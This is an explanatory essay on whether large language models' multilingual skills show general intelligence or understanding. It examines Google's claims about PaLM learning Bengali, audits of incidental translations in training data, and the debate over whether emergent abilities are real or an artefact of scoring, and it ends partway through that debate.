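# Multilingual Ability, General Intelligence and Understanding in Large Language Models

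## The two questions and the terms they need

In April 2023, Google executive James Manyika said on CBS's *60 Minutes* that one of the company's large language models could translate "all of Bengali" after very little prompting. Quartz retold this as a system teaching itself a language it had no training in. In March 2023, Microsoft researchers had described OpenAI's GPT-4 as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system with broad cognitive ability at about human level.

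A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to follow instructions. Critics of the broadcast told BuzzFeed News and their own followers that Google's model had Bengali in its training data. Their objection concerns whether broad skills that nobody specifically trained are a sign of progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). Other critics had long argued that no system of this kind understands the text it produces. That argument concerns a separate question, whether LLMs understand language as people do.

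Answering one question does not settle the other. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue that current LLMs have general intelligence insofar as individual people have it. They also deny that the skill is merely verbal, because language compresses knowledge about reality, and an LLM can extract that knowledge and apply it, for example to suggest what a biologist should test next. This answers yes to both questions, at least if one judges understanding by what a system can do with language. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) takes the opposite position on both. It reserves "intelligence" for learning and solving problems quickly and parsimoniously, with concepts that are easy to adapt to new problems, and it treats intelligence as a property of understanding. On that view, even a very long list of capabilities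 does not establish intelligence or understanding.

It is just as coherent to answer yes to one question and no to the other. Freeborn (2026) proposes in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that a system understands some property of a target when it contains an adequate internal model of it, one that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the target and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often meet this standard. A program that only forecasts the weather could presumably meet it too, so one can grant that some systems understand and deny that any system is AGI. Conversely, an article on machine consciousness in Scientific American distinguishes conscious machines from machines that only display intelligent behaviour. Someone who accepts that distinction and thinks understanding requires experience can call a model generally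 intelligent and still deny that it understands anything.

Researchers' opinions about AGI and about understanding tend to go together, though loosely. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) analysed the answers of 327 active researchers in natural-language processing, the field that builds and studies language models. They found that 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps toward AGI, and 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense. The rank correlation between the two answers was 0.42, where 1 would mean that they always rose together and 0 that they were unrelated.

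### How a model is trained and prompted

Text enters an LLM as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" before replacing each part with an identifying number. The network converts every number into a vector, a long list of values that encodes what the token might mean, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a token's vector takes in information from the tokens before it. The vector for "bat", for instance, may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

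Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, consists of adjusting the network so that those probabilities improve. Suppose that the training text contains the sentence "The capital of Bangladesh is Dhaka" and that, after the first five words, the model gives "Dhaka" a probability of 0.05. (Treat it as a single token.) The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 3.0. The training procedure then nudges the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. Had the probability been 0.6, the penalty would have been about 0.5. Averaged over a text of N tokens, the quantity that training pushes down is

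L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability that the model gave it on the basis of the tokens before it. Facts, grammar and translation appear nowhere in the formula. Yet a low penalty on the sentence about Dhaka takes something that does the work of a geographical fact, and a low penalty on a page that gives each sentence in English and then in Bengali takes something that does the work of translating. A good deal of the dispute is about what that something is.

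Few people use a model that has only been through pretraining. Developers usually train it further on examples of instructions and good responses, and on feedback from human raters. "Reasoning" models are also trained to write intermediate text before they answer. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that these later stages rewrite the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a filter on top. Ordinary use after training does not change the weights. The product around the model selects each token from the model's probabilities, either by always taking the most likely one or by drawing at random, and it may add a search engine or other tools. It can be reasonable to say that nobody taught a model fresh from pretraining to translate, but this is much harder to establish for a finished chatbot, whose makers may have tuned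 it on thousands of translation requests.

A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue. A zero-shot prompt states a task with no worked examples: *Translate "house" into Bengali.* A few-shot prompt includes some, as in this one, with the Bengali in Latin letters:

*water = jol, book = boi, house =*

The likely continuation is "bari", which is correct. The two completed pairs show that the task is translation and the language is Bengali, but they contain no information about the Bengali word for "house", so the model must have learned it in training. A short few-shot prompt mostly calls up a skill the model already has, so a report that a model picked up a language from "very little prompting" may be describing a skill learned in training. However, a prompt that holds an entire grammar and dictionary can supply knowledge that the weights lack.

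### Three senses of "untrained"

Skills that models were not trained for attract attention because researchers consider generalization central to intelligence. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 303 researchers from several fields, conducted in the winter of 2024–25. About 86% chose generalization, the successful handling of new kinds of data and situations, as a criterion of intelligence, and no other criterion was chosen more often. Only 29% considered the systems of that time intelligent, and 54% thought those systems lacked generalization. A skill that went beyond training would be relevant to that doubt. But people who call a language skill "untrained" or "unprompted" may mean any of three things.

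The strongest meaning is that the language was absent from the training data. The *60 Minutes* correspondent told viewers this about Bengali. To handle such a language, a model would have to get its knowledge from the prompt or from related languages through cross-lingual transfer, which means using in one language what it learned in another.

A weaker meaning is that the language was in the data but nobody deliberately taught the task. Google's spokesperson fell back on this version when BuzzFeed News asked, saying the model had learned to complete sentences in English, Bengali and other languages but had not been trained to translate between languages or answer questions. Developers usually teach translation with parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations. Even if they don't deliberately include such pairs, the training data can still contain them, because the web is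 full of bilingual pages. Bilingual text that gets into training data unintentionally is called incidental bilingualism. A company can therefore honestly say it never deliberately taught a model to translate, even if the training data included translations.

"Unprompted" can also describe output in a language the user did not ask for, such as a reply that drifts into Chinese halfway through an English conversation. The model may have been trained on more Chinese than almost any other language, so such a reply is not evidence that it acquired a language without data, even though it can look like initiative.

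The phrase "emergent ability" makes these meanings harder to separate. Strictly, it means an ability that larger models show and smaller ones lack, but people also apply it to any skill that developers did not deliberately train. After the broadcast, the linguist Emily Bender complained that "emergent properties" had become the respectable way of saying AGI. Fluency, in however many languages, is also not enough to establish intelligence or understanding. *Language and Thought* (2025) asks the reader to imagine a fluent idiot, a system that produces grammatical sentences vaguely relevant to the topic but otherwise makes little sense. The paper argues that LLMs are not like this and do reason across domains, but it has to base that argument on how they perform, because their command of language alone would not show it.

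### Four standards of understanding

"Understanding" is at least as hard to define. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements. EQUATION computes the distance as d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test LOOK-UP scores 83% and EQUATION 76%, because the formula leaves out air resistance, which affects real measurements. Someone who equates understanding with good performance will favour LOOK-UP, while someone who treats performance only as evidence of what goes on inside a system will favour EQUATION. They can disagree in this way even if they agree on every fact about the test. The accounts of understanding that the paper goes on to describe reduce to four standards.

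Correct use is the least demanding standard. A system understands a word or a subject if it performs well enough with it, and performance on new cases matters most. If asked for the distance fallen after 2.5 seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer because its table covers only whole seconds, while EQUATION gives about 31 metres. Experiments can test this standard directly, but only on a sample of cases. A general ability has to be inferred from a finite set of right answers, and that inference becomes less reliable once developers start to optimise for the test.

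The next standard is that understanding depends on having a world model, an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged and behaves, which the system uses to produce its answers. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, hold a demanding version of this view, in which people understand through concepts that include causal knowledge and so can work out what would happen if things were different. Researchers can test for a world model too, by looking for a representation in a network's activity, altering it, and checking whether the output changes as it should. Benchmark scores are only indirect evidence of one. Experiments cannot settle how rich or accurate a world model must be to count.

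Grounding is the connection between words and the things, perceptions or actions they are about. Some philosophers think an LLM's "strawberry" refers to strawberries because the people who wrote its training text had come across the fruit. Others think reference requires senses and a body, or an intention to communicate. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) argues that one must understand the world before one can understand language, so a system that has only read texts cannot do so, however fluent it seems. Experiments can measure what a model gains from images or from acting in an environment, but they cannot show whether an indirect link through human authors is enough for grounding. Access to more than text seems to matter to many researchers. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language, and 67% agreed when the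 model also had access to data such as images.

Experience is the most demanding standard. In an example Mitchell and Krakauer report, an LLM can use the word "tickle" but has never had the sensation. On this view, understanding the word means connecting it with the sensation, not with more words. No experiment can currently test whether a machine meets this standard, because there is no accepted way to measure experience. According to Scientific American, the two dominant theories of consciousness reach opposite conclusions about engineered systems. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) discusses several indicators of experience, including world models, self-models and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), and observes that the same features should also improve general intelligence. A developer who cared only about capability might therefore build all of them, so finding them in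 an LLM would not be strong evidence of experience.

Humanlike understanding means the kind of grasp of meaning that people have. Authors disagree about which of these standards it includes, so they often conclude that LLMs understand in one sense but not in another. Lin, for example, credits LLMs with functional understanding, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but denies them the embodied, experiential kind. Keller and Eisenmann object to treating understanding as all or nothing, since cognitive abilities come in degrees even among people. Two authors who seem to contradict each other may be using different standards. Only 36% of the researchers in the 2022 survey thought that text-based tests could measure understanding.

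### Where the rival accounts predict different things

Much of the argument can still be put to the test. On one account, an LLM's skills are recombinations of patterns in its training text. On the other, training has produced concepts and procedures that work well beyond that text. Actual models may fall somewhere in between, and no result of this sort will reveal whether a system has experiences. But the two accounts lead to different expectations in at least four places:

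- If skill comes straight from the text, a model's ability in a language should follow the amount of that language in its training data, and translation should suffer when researchers take the incidental translations out. With strong cross-lingual transfer, small languages should do better than their share of the data suggests.
- Given a grammar and a word list for a language it has never encountered, a model with general procedures should be able to apply the rules and translate. A model that depends on familiar patterns should get little from the rules, and at most copy from whatever example sentences come with them.
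- A model with general concepts should represent "small" in much the same way inside the network whether the word arrives in English or in Bengali. Separate stores of patterns for separate languages would show little overlap.
- Answers that rest on a grasp of the problem should survive a change of wording or an unfamiliar situation, and answers that rest on surface patterns should often break. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points to models that answer a question perfectly in one wording and struggle with it in another.

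## Training data: where a model's Bengali came from

Google demonstrated its model's Bengali eleven months before *60 Minutes* did. In his keynote at the company's developers' conference in May 2022, chief executive Sundar Pichai (2022) presented PaLM, an LLM with 540 billion parameters, or weights. His prompt contained two sample questions in Bengali, each answered in both Bengali and English. PaLM then correctly named the national song of Bangladesh. Pichai did not find this very surprising, since one would expect Bengali texts to mention it. He put more emphasis on the next answer, a list of popular pizza toppings in New York City, because fewer people are likely to have written about those in Bengali. He was impressed that PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English" and that nobody had explicitly taught it to translate or to answer questions.

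This claim allows for any amount of Bengali in the training data, as long as none of it came with an English translation. By the broadcast of April 16, 2023, the claim had become stronger. In the transcript, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, correspondent Scott Pelley describes a Google program that adapted on its own when someone prompted it in a language "which it was not trained to know". Manyika's remark about "all of Bengali" comes immediately after this, and he adds that the discovery led Google to start work on a thousand languages.

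Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, answered that PaLM's paper lists Bengali among its training languages. According to BuzzFeed News, the paper gives Bengali's share of the training data as 0.026%. Mitchell explained the effect of the prompt by saying that if a model has trained on Bengali, a Bengali prompt will easily steer it into using what it learned of the language. Bender asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it. Bjarnason's *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes* (2023) quotes a post in which Bender argued that a system's performance is bound to surprise people if its makers create ignorance about the training data. AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* reports that Mitchell suspected Google of not understanding its own system and of having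 an incentive not to.

Google's spokesperson replied that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali, and Pichai did not deny it in his keynote. The spokesperson also said that PaLM had learned to complete Bengali sentences but not to translate, which concerns what Google set out to teach. The reply did not repeat Pichai's claim about parallel sentences, which was the one someone could check.

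Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens, of which 0.026%, or about 203 million, were in Bengali. Even if PaLM's tokenizer cut every Bengali word into four pieces, that would be some 50 million words, as much as 500 novels of 100,000 words each and far more than most people read in a lifetime. Pelley's version of the story was therefore wrong. Bengali was still a small part of the training data, even among the languages other than English. *Multilingual Large Language Models and Curse of Multilinguality* (2024) puts the total at 124 languages, with about 22% of the tokens in languages other than English, and roughly one in 850 of those tokens was Bengali.

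### The search for translations

Pichai's narrower claim took longer to check. In May 2023, a month after the broadcast, *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) reported an audit of PaLM's training data. Two of the three researchers worked at Google, and the team could search all 780 billion tokens.

They first cut the training text at document boundaries, so that every piece, which they call an instance, came from a single web page, book or conversation and ran to at most 2,048 tokens. A program then tagged each token with a language. An instance counted as bilingual if it had a run of at least ten English tokens and a run of at least five tokens in one of 44 other languages. (For Chinese, Japanese and Korean they counted characters.)

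Bilingual text does not always contain translations, so the researchers read 100 of the English-French instances. Fifty-five contained no translations. Some of these were web pages with unrelated passages in both languages, others cited French titles or names, and a few were conversations in which people switched between the two. Twenty contained translations, and 20 more had looser links between the languages, such as a forum discussion of how to say something in French. The remaining five were errors.

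The researchers counted the translations using a second network, which converts sentences into vectors and places sentences with the same meaning close together, whatever their language. Within each bilingual instance, they matched every sentence in the less frequent language with its nearest neighbour in the other. They kept a pair if its vectors were close enough and it passed further checks, such as neither sentence being more than twice as long as the other.

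They found over 30 million translation pairs, including some for each of the 44 languages. About 1.4% of all instances were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one translation pair. For Bengali, they counted 826,933 monolingual instances and 64,012 that mixed it with English. Of the mixed instances, 16,138 contained translations, which yielded 43,046 pairs. These counts are reasonably consistent with the reported total of 203 million Bengali tokens. Spread over the 826,933 monolingual instances, that total comes to about 245 tokens each, a plausible length in a collection that was half social media conversations.

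PaLM had therefore seen tens of thousands of parallel sentences in Bengali and English. The researchers warned that their tools might work less well for languages with little text, and they checked only French by hand. But Pichai's statement would be true only if all 43,046 pairs were mistakes. The count is also too low in some respects, because it leaves out translations shorter than a sentence, pairs that link Bengali to a language other than English, and any translation in a different document from its original.

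The pairs were also good enough to learn from, at least in French. Briakou and colleagues trained a conventional French-to-English translation system on 3.3 million of the pairs they had found, and it scored 37.3 BLEU. The same system scored 38.1 when they trained it on an equal number of pairs from a standard collection made for the purpose. (BLEU measures, from 0 to 100, how many words and short word sequences a machine translation shares with a human one.)

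None of this contradicts Google's claim that it never deliberately taught PaLM to translate. This was incidental bilingualism on a large scale. Across the 44 languages, the number of translation instances rose almost in step with the number of ordinary instances in the language (a correlation of 0.94), so anyone who collects enough Bengali from the web will also collect Bengali translations.

### What a little prompting did

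Manyika said that very little prompting had been enough. To test the effect of prompting, the audit by Briakou and colleagues had the full PaLM translate 1,012 sentences from English Wikipedia into each of the languages. They scored the results from 0 to 100 with chrF, which compares short sequences of characters with those in a human translation and suits languages whose words take many endings. With the plain label "Bengali:" and no examples, PaLM scored 27.8. The score rose to 43.5 when the researchers replaced that label with the language's own name in Bengali script. With the English label and five worked examples, it reached 47.2.

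The one-word label changed the language of the output but supplied no Bengali grammar or vocabulary. The share of PaLM's sentences that were in Bengali rose from 66.5% with the English label to 99.5% with the Bengali one. A rough calculation suggests that this accounts for nearly the whole gain in score. If sentences in the wrong language score zero, the Bengali sentences produced under the English label must have averaged about 42 (27.8 ÷ 0.665), close to the 43.5 that PaLM scored with the Bengali label.

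Translation in the other direction, from Bengali into English, supports this. Under the plain label, 99.3% of PaLM's output was in the right language, and switching to the Bengali label lowered the score from 30.8 to 28.6 BLEU. Five examples raised it to 35.4, but PaLM could already read Bengali reasonably well without them. These results fit Mitchell's account, in which the prompt steers the model to knowledge it already has, much better than the idea that the model learned the language from the prompt. The researchers even found two Bengali pairs in the training data in which "Bengali:" introduced the translated text, as it does when people ask a model to translate.

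### Taking the translations out

PaLM's training data contained translations, but PaLM may not have needed them to learn to translate. If its skill came directly from them, a model trained without them should translate badly. Briakou and colleagues could hardly retrain a model of PaLM's size to test this, so they trained smaller ones, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on a sample of the same data. Blocks of text with translations made up 0.5% of the sample, other bilingual text 1.0%, and text in a single foreign language 14.1%. The rest was English. The researchers then removed these groups one after another, each time replacing the removed text with more of the next group to keep the total amount of text the same.

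The table gives the average scores, in BLEU, for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no examples in the prompt.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without any bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| Without any foreign-language text | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Removing the translations, which made up half a percent of the training text, cut the smaller model's score by more than half and the larger model's by less than 8%. The gap was smaller but remained when the prompt included five examples. The smaller model then lost 5.9 of its 14.8 points, and the larger one lost 3.0 of 30.4.

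The bottom row is the strangest, because a model supposedly trained only on English could still translate, and at 8 billion parameters it did so fairly well. (The paper also reports 25.9 for this model with five examples, but that is probably a copying error, since the column repeats the scores of the model without bilingual text for every language.) Briakou and colleagues found that the model had this ability only for languages in Latin script, and they suggest two explanations. The language tagger may have missed some foreign text, and a larger model may learn more from it. Or the model may have used the resemblance between languages that share a script, as an English reader does when guessing the meaning of the French "information".

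Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, observed something like this during training. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on nine languages, without deliberately adding parallel text, and saved a copy every 185 million tokens. They then asked each copy to translate single words. For a long time the model mostly copied, and at the peak 56.3% of its outputs repeated a word from the prompt. Copying works when a Spanish word is spelled the same in Portuguese, but it can also lead to errors, such as turning the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken) into the French "irréparable". The model first learned to translate words that shared all their tokens with their translations, then words that shared some. It began to translate words that shared none only after about 11 billion tokens, and by the end it got 32.1% of all the test words right. English and Bengali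 use different scripts, so a model can't get far between them by copying, and whatever PaLM did with Bengali falls under the harder skill of translating words that share no tokens.

We can learn little about Bengali directly from the experiments with smaller versions of PaLM, because those models could barely translate it. The model with 1 billion parameters scored below 1 BLEU on Bengali into English even with all of its data. The 8-billion model, with five examples, averaged only 6.6 across the 29 languages with the least text, which include Bengali, while the full PaLM scored 35.4 on Bengali.

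The full PaLM's scores, however, suggest cross-lingual transfer. The test uses the same English sentences for every language, so scores for translation into English are roughly comparable. With five examples, PaLM scored 35.4 from Bengali and 32.9 from Spanish, although it had seen about 90 times as many instances in Spanish and 130 times as many translation pairs. From Gujarati, with only 5,333 pairs, it scored 37.5. Part of this may be due to how freely the human translators worked in each language, and additional Spanish probably helps less once a model has seen enough. But if PaLM had learned each language only from that language's own text, Bengali and Gujarati should be far behind. It more likely learned English, and perhaps much of how to translate, from the rest of the data, and needed comparatively little Bengali to connect the language to that knowledge.

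### An open corpus, with and without its translations

Outsiders cannot repeat the audit of PaLM's training data because Google has not released it, but they can audit open collections. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) did so and also trained models on the result. They searched 240 billion tokens of web text in English, German, Spanish and French, and found that about 2% of documents mixed English with one of the other languages. Of those, 72% switched between languages without translating, as in forum posts and product reviews. Another 14% were accidental mixtures, such as an English page with a French notice about installing Flash Player, and 14% were real translations, from doctoral theses with abstracts in two languages, online dictionaries and Airbnb listings.

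Shao and colleagues then trained twelve models with 1.35 billion parameters each, four for every language pair. The models trained on all the documents averaged 22.3 BLEU in translation. Those trained without the mixed documents averaged 9.8, a loss of 56%. PaLM's smallest relative lost a similar 59% in the comparable test, when it was trained without bilingual text and given five examples. Putting back only the translated documents raised the score to 20.2, while putting back only the language-switching ones raised it to 12.4, though there were five times as many.

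The models trained without mixed documents tended to keep the gist of a sentence and lose its details. One translated "The students should receive a grant immediately" into good German but left out "immediately", and another turned a man's "kids" into his "family". Shao and colleagues conclude that the translations in the training data had mainly taught models which words match across languages.

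Other skills hardly depended on the mixed documents. Without them, the models' scores fell by about 10% on average when they had to answer questions in one language about a text in another, and changed by at most 4% on tests of comprehension and reasoning. Pichai's Bengali demonstration was not, strictly speaking, a test of translation. He asked PaLM about pizza in Bengali, and the facts it needed were probably in English text, so it had to carry facts from one language to another. That ability held up best when Shao and colleagues removed the translations. However, they worked with three European languages and 60 billion tokens of each, about 300 times the amount of Bengali that PaLM had. It is still uncertain whether a language with as little training text as Bengali would do as well without its translations.

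### How little text it takes

Several research groups had already reported a similar surprise, in which models supposedly trained only on English did well in other languages. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022) used a language classifier to check every line of six text collections that developers had used as English, except the largest, which it sampled. All six contained other languages, in amounts from about 300,000 to 406 million tokens, including one that its makers had filtered to keep only English. The foreign text made up less than 1% of each collection, which is within the error rate of a good classifier, so even a more careful developer would have had trouble removing it.

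They then tested the models in about fifty languages on tasks such as labelling words as nouns or verbs. RoBERTa, a model from 2019, performed better in languages with more text that had leaked into its training data, with rank correlations between 0.51 and 0.69 depending on the test. Similarity to English mattered less. The pattern was weaker for BERT and T5. Blevins and Zettlemoyer attribute this to those models' tokenizers, which replace many characters in non-Latin scripts with a blank marker, discarding the text. These results are correlations and don't show that the leaked text caused the better performance. One way to test that would be to train a model on text that is certainly all English, but Blevins and Zettlemoyer doubt that anyone can assemble enough of it.

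The classifier also made mistakes. In one collection of stories, over a quarter of the "foreign" lines that the researchers checked were English, many of them dialogue. In a collection of books, it labeled "Dere's buzzards circlin' ova dem trees" as foreign. Even allowing generously for such errors, a language that makes up close to zero percent of the training data can still account for millions of words, so a tiny percentage doesn't show that a model learned the language without data.

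A more controlled experiment suggests how quickly a model can use such scraps. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Crosslingual Structural Priming and the Pre-Training Dynamics of Bilingual Language Models*, trained a small model on Dutch alone for half a million steps and then on equal parts of Dutch and English. They tested it with structural priming, a method from psychology. A person who has just read "the chef gives a hat to the swimmer" is more likely to use "to" in the next such sentence, rather than the form "the chef gives the swimmer a hat". If a Dutch sentence has this effect on an English one, the speaker must in some way treat the two constructions as the same.

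The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the English version with "to", relative to the version without it, after Dutch sentences of each kind. A significant effect appeared 120 steps into the English training, when the model had been trained on 983,040 tokens of English, about one two-hundredth of the amount of Bengali in PaLM's data. Dutch and English are closely related, though, and the Dutch text may have contained some English, since there was a weak effect before the English training began. Sharing a sentence pattern across languages is also much less than being able to translate. The model that Körner and colleagues trained had been given nearly 700 million tokens of each language other than English before it translated its first words without shared tokens. Even so, a model evidently doesn't have to learn the grammar of a second language from scratch.

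### Translation without parallel text

The skill can also come from sources other than incidental translations, as Google had shown in the same keynote of May 2022. Before discussing PaLM, Pichai announced 24 new languages for Google Translate, including Quechua, which Google had added with what he called a monolingual approach. The system learned to translate each language without seeing direct translations of it, because there was not enough parallel text. Native speakers helped Google judge whether the results were good enough to be useful.

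Pichai did not explain the mechanism, but researchers had by then developed a standard way of doing this. One network learns two tasks at once. It learns to translate between languages with plenty of parallel text, such as Spanish and English, and in a language such as Quechua it learns only to fill in words that the developers have removed from ordinary sentences. Because the same weights handle all the languages, the network tends to represent sentences with similar meanings in similar ways, so some of its skill in translating Spanish into English carries over to Quechua.

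The first results are rough, but back-translation improves them. The network translates a real Quechua sentence into poor English. The developers then train it in the opposite direction, with the poor English as the input and the real Quechua as the correct answer. Because a person wrote the Quechua, the network learns to produce genuine Quechua even though the English is faulty. As its translations improve, the developers can use them to make better pairs and repeat the process.

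So a network can learn to translate a language from monolingual text, provided that it learns to translate other languages from parallel text. This is real cross-lingual transfer, but engineers designed the training to produce it. PaLM was trained only to predict the next token. Its training data contained millions of incidental translations between English and languages such as French and German, and these could have served the same purpose as the parallel text in a system like Google Translate. Some of PaLM's ability to translate Bengali would then have come from translations between English and French. The audit can't rule this out, and the scores for Bengali and Gujarati make it plausible.

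### From exposure to use

An audit of training data is a good way to refute claims that something is absent from it. Briakou and colleagues' discovery of the pairs was enough to refute the claim that PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences", and no experiment on the model was needed. The discovery doesn't establish how PaLM used those pairs, because the same text can have very different effects depending on how it is presented to a model.

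When a model sees parallel text can determine whether it ends up able to translate. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) compares models trained on the same parallel text at different points in training. Models that saw it at the beginning learned to translate between English and Chinese, then lost the ability completely after training moved on to other data. The number of translation pairs in the training data therefore doesn't show whether a model can still translate.

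Pairing sentences with their translations also matters, apart from the amount of text. *OpenSeal* (2026) describes an open model for the languages of Southeast Asia, built by further training an existing model on parallel text. In one version, the developers kept the English sentences but replaced their translations with unrelated text in the same languages. The score for translation into English fell from 38.0 to 23.2, and the score for translation out of English fell from 31.1 to 22.0. Scores on two reasoning tests did not change significantly, much as in the experiment by Shao and colleagues. The developers had to train a second model to learn this, because they could not have seen it from the word counts of the two training sets.

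There was no second model of PaLM's size to compare it with. Briakou and colleagues conclude only that bilingual text partly explains the translation skills of the smaller models. It remains unknown how much of PaLM's Bengali came from those 43,046 pairs rather than from the 203 million tokens of Bengali around them or the billions of tokens in other languages. The share could well differ between translating a sentence and answering a question about pizza.

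## Scale: whether new abilities appear suddenly

PaLM translated Bengali fairly well, while its much smaller relatives, trained on the same kind of text, barely could. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of abilities that seemed to arrive with size in this way. They called these abilities emergent in the strict sense, that larger models have them and smaller ones do not. (Google had used the word for Bengali in its looser sense.)

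Researchers look for emergent abilities by plotting models' scores on a task against their size, or against the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. If an ability is emergent, scores stay close to random guessing until some threshold, then climb well above chance. Someone who had only the smaller models' scores could not have predicted the climb by extending the line.

Three-digit addition is a standard example. As *Large Language Models and Emergence* recounts, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right and one with 13 billion got 8%, but one with 175 billion got 80%. Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about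 eight times as much computation.

Most skills improved smoothly as models grew. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) reports this pattern for most of the tasks in BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks by 450 researchers. The size at which a given skill appeared also varied between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, but two older models, each more than twice as large, did not. They suggest better training data as one reason. Answering questions in Persian required both PaLM's training data and at least 62 billion parameters.

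### Why a jump seemed to matter

Wei and colleagues took their idea of emergence from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", and compared the jumps in ability to phase transitions, such as water cooling steadily and then freezing. A skill that arrives this way may seem to show that the network has reorganised itself around a general method, because a stock of remembered patterns would be expected to grow gradually. Developers had not asked for the skill, and they could not know which others had come with it or would follow in a larger model.

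These jumps raised both hope and fear, because if abilities can appear without warning, AGI might too. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) connects them with an open letter from that spring, in which more than a thousand signatories called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments and warned of unpredictable models with "emergent capabilities".

### Five digits

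*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed that many jumps in ability come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The model then gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

| Probability that each digit is right | Probability that all five are right | Average number of wrong digits |
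|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

Per-digit accuracy rises by the same amount from each row to the next. But under exact-match scoring, which gives credit only for a perfect answer, the first step adds 5 percentage points and the last adds 26. More generally, if the average penalty per token falls with the number of parameters N as (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative, then per-token accuracy is p = exp(−(N/c)^α). Accuracy on an answer of L tokens is about p^L, so the apparent jump is sharper for longer answers.

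We can apply the same reasoning to the addition scores of 1%, 8% and 80%. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the cube roots give an accuracy of about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. Accuracy per digit then rises by roughly 19 points for each doubling in size between the first two models and 13 between the last two, so the late surge disappears. Digits aren't really independent, and three models are very few, but these scores can be explained without a sudden change in the network.

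Short tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets each digit right 30% of the time will solve 0.24% of five-digit problems, so on a 100-problem test it will most likely score zero and appear to have no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether new abilities appear suddenly by having four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. On the longer answers, exact-match accuracy jumped as the models got larger. When the researchers instead counted wrong digits in the same outputs, performance improved steadily with size. With more test problems, even the smallest model beat chance on exact match.

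They also went through the published results on BIG-bench. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed a jump, and over 92% of the jumps that Wei had identified by hand came from exact match or multiple-choice grading, both of which score an answer as 1 or 0. This count alone is weak evidence, because a metric used on more tasks has more chances to show a jump. Changing the metric gave stronger evidence. Google's LaMDA models improved abruptly on some tasks under multiple-choice grading but not under the Brier score, which depends on how much probability a model gives to the right option.

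Finally, the researchers produced sudden jumps in vision models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. Small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs made steadily smaller errors as they grew. But when the researchers counted a photograph as reconstructed only if the error was below a cutoff, the ability to reconstruct photographs seemed to emerge suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they had to get several in a row right.

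These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but Schaeffer and colleagues added that LLMs might still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in the interview with Stanford HAI, saying of AGI that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming".

### Jumps that remain

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that all-or-nothing success is often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, so partial credit for 37 is not much use. This justifies reporting exact match but gives little reason to think that anything sudden happened inside the model, since the demand for a perfect answer comes from the user. Wei's stronger reply is that on some tasks the jump remained under less strict scoring. When models converted phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, for instance, even the probability they gave to the correct answer rose abruptly.

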